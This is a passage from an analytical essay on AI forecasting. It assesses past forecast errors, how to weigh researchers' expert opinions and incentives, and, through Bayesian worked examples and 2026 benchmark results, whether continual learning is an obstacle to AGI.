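Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit found flaws that could limit even a perfect programmer to about 84%. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions explained the shortfall, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems. But it wrote this before the audit found that models had seen some of the answers.

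The error on revenue was much larger. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so their forecasts would have been far too low even with the right starting point. They underestimated revenue despite being more optimistic about AI than almost anyone.

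Its members also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Under OpenAI's rules, meaningful help to someone with basic training was enough for a high rating, but many had assumed that the rating required a new kind of threat.

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The two groups forecast 2025 about equally well, and the slight advantage of those who expected them later could easily have been chance.

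### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have made failed forecasts since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky expected researchers to have substantially solved the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Both forecasts concerned AGI and were wrong by decades.

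Later failures mostly concerned products. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but by then it had none carrying the public. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024. Waymo carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, so the technology was possible, but it needed many more years of work on rare and dangerous situations than the companies had expected.

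Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are still busy. Software became good at spotting particular conditions on scans, but radiologists also do procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton overestimated how much of the job is reading images.

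*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions about the period leading up to a rapid takeoff during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

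The 65% figure depends on judgement. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first. Without that step, the median is 84%. Their published graph of coding time horizons also contained an error. Progress was 66% of the pace shown on the graph but 104% of the pace their model implied. One of the graders later wrote on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved even further ahead of the scenario.

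In 2023, Metaculus users' median date for the first "weakly general AI" was around 2026, but by July 2026 it had also moved later, to August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass a strict Turing test, a set of Winograd schemas and a school mathematics exam, and to learn an old video game quickly. The later date could reflect doubts that anyone will run all four tests on one system, as well as doubts about the technology. A median date should also turn out too early about half the time.

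### Which failures people remember

People still quote the bold forecasts of Simon, Musk and Hinton because they made them under their own names. Few people remember that superforecasters gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, because that number was a group median in a long report. People also tend to remember forecasts as stronger than they were. They often say Hinton predicted that radiologists would lose their jobs by 2021, which is more than he said.

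Successful forecasts are selected in a similar way. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario of AI progress up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history of those years. That is a real achievement, but people went back to his scenario because it came true, and nobody has counted the 2021 scenarios that didn't.

A list of failed AGI forecasts can't show that experts as a group expect AGI too soon, because until AGI arrives, the only forecasts that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. Suppose that in 1965 a hundred experts had each named a year for its arrival, spread evenly from 1970 to 2170. By 2026, more than a quarter of them would have been wrong, all by being too early, and the rest could not yet be judged. The record would look the same whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2150.

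The list is still useful against individual arguments. Simon and Minsky were confident experts and were wrong by a wide margin, so confidence and expertise can't be enough to establish a date. The same goes for confident experts who say AGI is far away. Hofstadter expected "anything even remotely like a human mind" to take hundreds of years, and told an interviewer in 2023 that progress had caught him completely off guard.

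### Correcting a measured bias

The simplest way to correct a forecast for past errors is to adjust its speed. *AI 2027* showed a takeoff beginning 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 65% of the predicted pace, those become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The *AI 2027* team also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Using the 84% figure, with no allowance for slower growth, the takeoff would end in mid-2028, so the choice of average alone changes the end date by a year. Kokotajlo has since returned to a 2027 forecast.

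Benchmark scores need a different method, because adding 20 points to a forecast of 88% would give 108%. Comparing odds avoids this problem. On Cybench, the 2025 survey's forecast was 62% (odds of 1.63) and the result was 82% (odds of 4.56), so the odds were 2.8 times as high as forecast. This ratio was 1.8 for OSWorld, 1.03 for FrontierMath and 0.58 for SWE-bench Verified. The geometric mean of the four ratios is 1.3.

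Suppose the same people forecast 60% for a new benchmark, which is odds of 1.5. Multiplying by the average ratio of 1.3 raises the odds to 1.95, or 66%. But four ratios that range from 0.58 to 2.8 could easily average 1.3 by luck. A cautious forecaster would raise the forecast only part of the way, perhaps to 63%, and raise it further if the next few results also came in high.

Finding the cause of the error is better still. In 2020 Cotra built a model that estimated when AI would transform the economy by comparing the computing power it would need with the power that companies could afford. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's assessment that she was close on spending and hardware prices but far too low on algorithms. She had assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the same computing power becomes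 3.7 times as effective at the first rate and 243 times as effective at the second. Her estimate had come mainly from research on an old image-recognition task, where the easy improvements were already in use. A forecaster who knows this can replace her figure for algorithms and keep the rest of the model.

A correction can also come too late. Steinhardt had already removed most of his bias by 2022, so raising his new forecasts to make up for the errors of 2021 would have made them worse. A forecaster who expects to raise her estimates again next year should, by conservation of expected evidence, raise them now.

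### Why the correction may not carry over

Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low because people choose benchmark tasks that are easy to specify and score, which is where reinforcement learning works best, and because companies compete to top the rankings. These reasons may not apply outside benchmarks. Cotra makes this point about her own list of milestones, and she writes in Planned Obsolescence that she won't mechanically raise her probabilities for extreme events just because AI reached the earlier milestones early.

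Economic forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions, so no single correction would fix them. AI revenue in 2025 was nearly twice the forecast, while robotaxis took years longer than their makers had promised. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI worth paying for, but it can grow quickly while people still do the hardest parts of the work. Neither result is much evidence of how soon AI could do that work without people.

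We have no measured bias with which to correct AGI forecasts. The institute's panel gives an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, though the wording of such questions affects the answers. The panel underestimated progress in programming, which is a reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but only to the extent that its members based them on how fast they expected benchmark scores to rise.

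Many forecasters don't reason that way. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about whether high benchmark scores mean that AGI is near. Two people who disagree in this way can make the same forecast for next year's scores, and then the results can't support one view over the other. This may be why forecasters who expect AGI soon and those who expect it much later did equally well in 2025. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about the risk of a catastrophe by 2100.

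A forecaster can still use the benchmark record if she applies it only to the part of her forecast that it covers. Suppose she expects AGI in 20 years, with the first ten devoted to skills that a computer can check and the other ten to skills it can't, such as managing a project with many people over several months. If AI is reaching milestones 40% faster than she predicted, speeding up the whole forecast would shorten it to about 14 years, while speeding up only the checkable half would shorten it to about 17. She has very little data on the other half, but one example is Cotra's forecast for organising parties and weddings, which was roughly on schedule in August 2026.

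## How much weight expert opinion about obstacles deserves

Whether people believe that something is missing from present AI or that nothing is, most of them believe it because a researcher they respect said so. Researchers know far more than their audience, but they disagree with each other, so the audience has to decide whom to trust and on which questions.

### What an AI researcher is expert in

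*Experts* (Goldman 2001) describes a cognitive expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and can use it to answer new questions correctly. AI researchers clearly meet this standard on some questions. When they change how a model learns, they often find out within days or weeks whether it helped, and they do this hundreds of times in a career. They get no such practice at predicting when AI will gain a missing ability, because each ability arrives only once, often after decades.

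Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed made three kinds of claim in one interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton said that a language model's parameters never change while people are using it. Javed added that updating a whole network on a single new example damages what it has already learned. Sutton called this damage "totally curable" and hoped to have much better methods within a couple of years.

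Outsiders can check the first claim by asking developers how their products work. The two men's expertise is strongest on the second, since they have spent years running such experiments. The third is a forecast about their own unfinished work, and knowing exactly why networks forget helps only modestly in predicting when they will stop forgetting.

Someone can also be sure that an obstacle exists and still expect it to be overcome soon. Sutton, for example, thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence but that the rest is within reach.

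O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to surveys that treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. They cite research in the sociology of technology predicting that the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further, arguing that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This claim is too sweeping for questions on which experts get quick feedback, but it fits the forecasting record quite well. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts were about as accurate as superforecasters with no special knowledge of AI.

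### Arguments, credentials and track records

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts when she can't judge the subject herself. He suggests looking at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests, and their track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can see whether the expert responds to objections. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other leaves those rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that fast, smooth answers may only mean that someone is good at debating.

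She can also notice when a claim gets weaker after an objection. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton called training on synthetic data, which programs generate, "just a big mistake". Sonya Huang, one of the investors interviewing him, replied that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations by hand, then granted that learning from simulation is obviously valuable. The claim had gone from "this is a mistake" to "this takes a lot of human work". The second version is much easier to defend, but it describes a much smaller obstacle for companies that can afford the engineers. Huang isn't a rival expert, though, so the exchange doesn't show how well Sutton's case would hold up against someone who trains language models for a living.

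Credentials don't settle this dispute, because LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared an earlier Turing Award and disagree about how far present methods will go. The award also recognises past inventions rather than skill at forecasting.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to check. If astronomers keep getting such questions right, a novice who doesn't understand their methods can still conclude that they know something she doesn't.

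Nobody has a record like that on obstacles to AI. Chollet and LeCun each made a clear prediction that was later tested against AI systems, but one or two cases per person are far too few. Even a famous success can be hard to interpret. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that use more and more computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. Huang called it the bible of the field, and many people take language models as proof that Sutton was right. Sutton thinks they are also a warning, because they depend on human writing, which is in finite supply. Readers who trust Sutton because he was right in 2019 therefore still have to decide whether to accept his interpretation of the lesson or his admirers'.

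Some philosophers object that applying these tests itself takes expertise. To score LeCun's prediction about the object on the table, for example, you need to decide whether GPT-4 learned the answer from text or from images. The objection works for close calls like that one but is weaker against a prediction that names a test, a score and a date.

### What the experts have at stake

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may not be due to bias, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising, but few readers would trust the two groups of studies equally.

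Almost everyone prominent in the dispute over AI has something to gain or lose.

| Researcher | View | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence | Founded AMI to pursue a rival approach |
| Richard Sutton | Language models lack most of intelligence, including learning after training | Co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning |
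| Gary Marcus | Deep learning needs something else alongside it | Known above all as a critic of language models |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI is about a decade away, and the remaining problems are hard but solvable (2025) | Helped found OpenAI; ran an education company when he said this |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI may surpass people in 5 to 20 years, though he had little confidence in the range (2023) | Pioneer of neural networks; left Google in 2023 |
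| Yoshua Bengio | Human-level AI could plausibly come in 5 to 20 years (2023) | Pioneer of neural networks; founded LawZero, a nonprofit working on safer AI |
| Dario Amodei | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer (2024) | Heads Anthropic |
| Jakub Pachocki | Deep learning may be less than a decade from superintelligence (2025) | Chief scientist of OpenAI |

The heads of the big AI companies benefit if investors think present methods are enough. A founder with a rival method benefits if investors think language models lack something he can soon supply, and Sutton makes this claim. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* reports that he and Javed left another AGI start-up, Keen Technologies, to rethink deep learning entirely. According to Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, they hope to build an agent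 that runs on 20 watts, about what a dim light bulb uses. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton mentioned that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing.

Money doesn't explain how these views began, however. LeCun published his case for a different architecture in 2022, while he still worked for Meta, and Sutton has held his views on learning for decades. They founded companies because of their beliefs, just as people who believe in scaling tend to join companies that can afford it. A financial stake may still make a belief harder to give up.

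Hinton and Bengio look like the most useful experts by this test. Neither runs a company that sells language models, and in 2023 both publicly gave much shorter AI timelines than they had before. But they also helped invent the approach behind these models, so its success vindicates their life's work, and Bengio's nonprofit depends on donors who take advanced AI seriously.

Academics who have no company also have interests. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, notes that universities can't afford to build the leading models. If scale is all that matters, much academic research matters less. The report also describes how the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and learned to avoid speculating about the future. A profession with that habit could underestimate progress without anyone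 being dishonest. Goldman thinks a novice would find such biases especially hard to detect, because the other experts she might consult share them.

Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a claim when the speaker has an interest in making it. Suppose the head of an AI company would say that nothing is missing 95% of the time if that were true, and 80% of the time if it were false. A listener who was 50% confident that nothing is missing should become only 54% confident after hearing him say so. If he instead admitted that something is missing, the likelihood ratio would be 0.20 / 0.05, or 4, and she should go from 50% to 80% confident that something is. By the same reasoning, we will learn little from LeCun's next criticism of language models but would learn a lot from a concession.

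### What the AAAI survey found

People who think an obstacle remains often cite the survey in the AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This is the best-known evidence that most researchers agree with them.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people who were interested enough in AGI to choose the topic.

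The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models in its headline, but the question was about current AI approaches in general. This makes the result stronger in one way, since respondents were doubting more than one kind of system, but it also makes the result vaguer. Someone who thinks AGI needs one simple addition that will take a year would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who thinks it needs a century of new science. The report lists long-term planning, continual learning and human-like memory of events among the gaps, and respondents could have disagreed widely about how long each would last.

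The answers are also old. AAAI published them in March 2025, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about an hour. METR has since listed one of at least 16 hours. We don't know how many respondents would answer differently today.

Another result from the same survey shows why a majority isn't enough to establish an obstacle. About 62% of respondents said that at least half of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. Four months later, language models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language. A respondent could fairly say that the question covered much more than mathematics, but mathematics is the kind of reasoning where symbolic methods should have had the greatest advantage.

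### Two wordings, 77 years apart

The dates experts give in surveys can also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 44 years. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median was 121 years.

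An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do. Perhaps people think of judges and nurses when they read "occupation" and of something narrower when they read "task".

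The gap appeared again in 2023, when Grace's team surveyed 2,778 respondents. The median date was 2047 when they were asked about tasks and 2116 when they were asked about occupations. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. If researchers had worked out a date from a detailed model of progress, a change of wording could hardly have moved it by about seven decades.

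O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction or a similar catastrophe. In their own survey of 4,260 researchers, they instead asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Because only 3% named existential risk, O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. The answers don't fully support that conclusion, because a researcher who gives superhuman AI a 30% chance within ten years might still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. A survey would have to ask about obstacles directly to show what researchers think of them.

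It would help if surveys asked experts separately what the obstacle is and when it might be overcome. For example, a survey could ask whether present methods will ever produce AGI without a new idea, what that idea would have to provide, and how likely researchers are to find it within five years. It could also give different groups different wordings to show how much the wording affects the answers.

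### Combining forecasts

Suppose one expert gives superhuman AI a 10% chance within ten years and another gives it 60%. The plain average is 35%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1/9 and 3/2, and

√(1/9 × 3/2) = 0.41

which is a probability of 29%. The second method gives more weight to forecasts near 0 or 100%, so it suits experts who have earned the right to be that confident. The plain average is the better choice if you think one of the two has the right model and you can't tell which. With the accuracy of these forecasts in such doubt, the difference between 29% and 35% isn't worth much argument.

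Whether experts have separate evidence matters much more than how their estimates are averaged. Suppose two experts both began at 10%, and each then found evidence that raised their estimate to 30%. Any average of their estimates is 30%, which is right if they read the same paper. But if they made independent discoveries, each discovery multiplied the odds by 3.9, and someone who knows about both should estimate 62%.

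Goldman makes the same point about counting heads. Let X and Y be two experts who both assert a claim H. Together, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of

P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not-H) × P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, not-H)

If Y always repeats what X says, the numerator and denominator of the second fraction both equal 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, because the fraction is still 1. Y's agreement counts only if Y would have been more likely to object had X been wrong.

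For numerical estimates, such as the number of years until AGI, there is a simple formula. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

It comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n estimates with independent errors divides the variance by n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n instead, because the shared part of the error doesn't cancel out.

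| Experts | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 475 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, ten experts provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts provides more than two independent ones would. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AGI, but researchers read the same papers and use the same models, so it can't be close to zero. Surveying more researchers gives a more precise estimate of what they think, but after the first few dozen it adds hardly any evidence about whether they are right.

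Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when they reasoned in different ways. LeCun started from how machines might learn to predict what they see, Sutton from how animals learn by acting, and Marcus from how people use rules and concepts. All three concluded that language models lack something essential, which is better evidence than three opinions from one laboratory. They agree less about what is missing, though LeCun and Sutton both want systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it. On the other side, Amodei and Pachocki both rose at OpenAI and have seen much the same trends in AI progress. Their two opinions are therefore probably only slightly stronger evidence than one, although they may know things that outsiders don't.

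Experts who rely on the same argument should therefore be grouped before their estimates are averaged. If nine experts who share an argument say 10% and one who has separate evidence says 60%, a plain average gives 15%. Counting the nine as one gives 35%. The best estimate is probably in between, since nine people checking an argument are more likely to find a mistake in it than one.

### Whether past mistakes should count against the experts

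Researchers as a group have underestimated several kinds of progress, so there is a good case for adjusting their estimates toward faster progress. AAAI itself says that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of directing leading AI systems in ordinary English. Averaging forecasts doesn't remove errors that repeatedly fall in the same direction, so anyone who uses the uncorrected average will repeat them.

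But an expert can be wrong about how soon an obstacle will be overcome and still be right about what is missing. If a mechanic says a car needs a new gearbox and the repair will take a month, the part may arrive early, but the car still needed the gearbox. Likewise, Chollet was wrong about how soon a language model would solve his puzzles, but earlier models did lack the reasoning it used. Past errors are a reason to distrust an expert's view of what is missing only if that view led to them, as it did with LeCun's prediction about the object on the table.

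Suppose an expert is 80% sure that an obstacle to superhuman AI remains. She gives superhuman AI a 20% chance within five years if the obstacle exists and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 26%. If researchers have usually overcome obstacles twice as fast as she expected, the 20% should become 1 − 0.8², or 36%, assuming a constant yearly chance. That raises the overall forecast to 39%, even if she is still 80% sure of the obstacle. If she has also named several obstacles that turned out not to exist, a listener might cut the 80% to 60%, but this only raises the forecast to 42%, so most of the correction in this example comes from her timing. If she has already shortened her estimates, as Hinton and Bengio had in 2023, a listener shouldn't shorten them again for the same errors.

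The same standard applies to people who predicted fast progress. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by September the share across the industry was nowhere near that. *AI 2027* also predicted most of its early milestones too soon. Anyone who discounts LeCun because he was wrong about the object on the table, but excuses Amodei because he was wrong only about the date, is choosing experts by their conclusions. Amodei's error is a good reason to move his predicted dates later, but like most timing errors, it is weak evidence about whether present methods are enough.

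## The claim that continual learning is missing, weighed step by step

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that when researchers name one thing AI still lacks, they often name continual learning. A language model's parameters stay frozen after release, so it can use what is in its context window (the text it can read at one time) but keeps none of it when the conversation ends. Someone who explains her company's filing system to a chatbot on Monday has to explain it again on Tuesday, unless software has saved a note.

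### Patel's case

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known version of the claim in a June essay. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write. He rated them five out of ten, and his main complaint was that they didn't improve over time. If he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and told it what was wrong, its next suggestions were better, but the improvement was gone by the next session. His human editors, by contrast, had become very good by noticing small things over many months.

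He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. Nobody could learn to play just by reading the instructions, however good they became. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

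In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, and argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. The spending is fair evidence of what the companies expected in the next year or so, but a company that expected a solution in three years would still want a product that could use Excel now.

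Patel considered the objection that it is more efficient to teach a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it. He answered that much of any job is specific to one workplace. A biologist had told him that she spends time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher who was with them said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argued that nobody will build a training pipeline for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years.

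### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes gives a technical reason to doubt that language models will pick up continual learning from human text. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* starts with a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error. It begins with random parameters and adjusts them over a million rounds until it plays well. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the program's next move throughout this process. Its developers then freeze its parameters and have it continue as the program would. The transformer would have to reproduce the effects of a very long series of changes to the program's parameters without changing its own.

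Byrnes thinks a real transformer can't do this, although an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could, because it could consider every possible program, including the one whose output it was predicting. By his reasoning, a model can imitate a person who knows category theory, and the same person a month earlier, but it can't imitate the month of learning in a way that would extend to years of building a new field.

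Byrnes concludes only that real continual learning will come from an algorithm that changes parameters, not from imitating people who learn. He expects somebody to invent such an algorithm sooner or later, and he says his argument doesn't show that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

Byrnes also thinks that notes can't replace continual learning. He predicts that a model trained on text without any linear algebra, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books, though nobody has run the experiment. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below have computed. To follow a sentence about eigenvectors, the model must first make sense of matrices and matrix multiplication, all in one pass. It can write notes, but it reads them with the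 same unchanged parameters, so it can't understand them any better than the textbooks.

A commenter replied that writing removes the limit on depth, because the top layer's output becomes a word that the bottom layer can then process further. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that its own lower layers can use. Byrnes doubted that any text would be enough for such a model to understand eigenvectors in a single pass. The commenter agreed that current models would fail, but thought that automating AI research might not require learning this deep, because models already have knowledge of the relevant fields.

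Reasoning models are some evidence for the commenter's view, since writing out their reasoning lets them solve problems they couldn't solve in one pass. But they mostly use concepts from their training, so this doesn't settle whether they can master wholly new ones.

### Notes, retraining and self-made practice

The simplest substitute for continual learning is to let a model keep notes between sessions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to do this by scoring how well they perform with their notes on both similar and dissimilar tasks, and penalising long notes so that they fit in the context window. Its author had not tested the idea. Patel found that notes can lose important details. After Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, summarised a long session, it often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

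Developers can also keep retraining the model. In a reply to Patel, Kokotajlo described weekly and then daily training runs on data from real work as a clumsy stopgap. Retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, the damage to earlier learning that Javed described. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two ways around it. Developers can mix old material in with the new, or leave the original parameters alone and train a small set of extra ones (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to work from February 2026 by the AI company Sakana, in which a second network produces the extra parameters instantly from a document. Byrnes didn't count this as real continual learning, because he wants a system that can spend years building new knowledge on top of what it has already learned.

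Companies now sell versions of these substitutes. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, had raised $45 million for a platform that retrains open models on feedback from a customer's own applications. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a firm that leaves the main model unchanged and uses a second one to learn how an organisation works and rewrite the prompts. The firm's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, thinks the problem is mainly one of design and deployment, not necessarily a fundamental limit of the architecture. He is selling such a design, so his opinion is weak evidence. Trajectory's launch roughly fits Patel's forecast for 2026, but funding and customers are evidence of demand and don't show how well the products learn.

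A leaked transcript is more informative about what a leading developer thinks. According to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that continual learning is the next step after agents, and that models will start improving themselves once researchers have solved it. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. If it is genuine, the head of a language-model company has admitted that continual learning is missing, which is better evidence than the same claim from a rival, although he also treats solving it as the next step.

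Another possibility is that models will build their own training tasks. Patel thought it would be very hard for a model to turn general feedback into useful practice problems. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people learn in much the same way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Current AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but he sees both as shrinking differences of degree.

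Kokotajlo imagines thousands of copies of an AI finding out which skills they lack, building training environments and updating the shared model. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies collecting it could still learn faster. He concedes that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because the copies can't fight a thousand different wars. The same limit applies to much of what Patel has in mind, since only one laboratory prepares its slides that way.

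### What the experiments of 2026 measured

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment. It uses sequences of tasks in six fields, each with a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by doing the tasks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

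They ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every question. Their measure of learning is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A strong model that learns nothing has a gain of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with the full history in its context window. When the same model kept its own notes instead, its gain was 18.2%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, had a gain of 8.6% and cost the most to run. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

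So language models with frozen parameters do improve with experience. This counts against the statement in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* that they have made no progress on continual learning, unless only parameter changes qualify. But the improvement is small, and special memory systems did worse than keeping everything. The formula behind the 25.4% compares models with a perfect score, so the figure doesn't mean that they learn a quarter as well as people.

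*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on tasks closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job. An agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next. Across 17 combinations of model and software, giving agents feedback and a second try raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

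Those scores look worse than they are. If a system passes each assignment with probability p, regardless of what came before, it finishes all five with probability p^5, so a result of 23.3% implies that p is about 75%. Such a system would pass (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵)/5, or about 45%, of all the assignments, close to the actual 47.7%. These scores could therefore have come from a system that learned nothing or from one that learned just enough to keep up with harder assignments. The gain from feedback doesn't show which of these happened either, because it includes the benefit of a second try at the same assignment.

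### Which results bear on the claim

Suppose the claim is that present methods, however much they are scaled and tuned, will not produce a system that learns a white-collar job over six months as well as a capable new employee, and that AGI requires this ability. Someone who is 80% sure of the first part, and 75% sure of the second if the first is true, should be 60% sure of the whole claim. To be 90% sure of the whole claim, they would have to be about 95% sure of each part.

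Most of the famous capability jumps are little evidence for or against the claim that continual learning is missing. Olympiad problems and METR's tasks are self-contained, so a model can do them with what it knew when it was released. Byrnes thinks that a person who had read as much code as a language model has could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. The ARC-AGI-3 games are more relevant, because GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules as it played and remember them. But each game is short, and the 99.9% score came from software that kept the model's private reasoning.

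The table gives illustrative likelihoods, with each row taking the rows above it as known. A ratio above 1 counts against the obstacle.

| Result | Chance if nothing is missing | Chance if something is missing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| METR horizon of at least 16 hours, May 2026 | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Best gain of only about 25% on Continual Learning Bench, June 2026 | 30% | 50% | 0.6 |
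| 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Best score of only 47.7% on Continual Learning Exam, October 2026 | 45% | 50% | 0.9 |

The ratios multiply to 0.97, so someone who started at 60% should end at 61%. On these numbers, a year and a half of startling results barely changes the probability that continual learning is missing. The ARC-AGI-3 row is the easiest to dispute. Someone who thinks that learning a job is much like learning a game, only longer, might put the chance of Astra's score at 20% if continual learning is missing. That row's ratio would then be 3, and the probability of the obstacle would fall to 44%.

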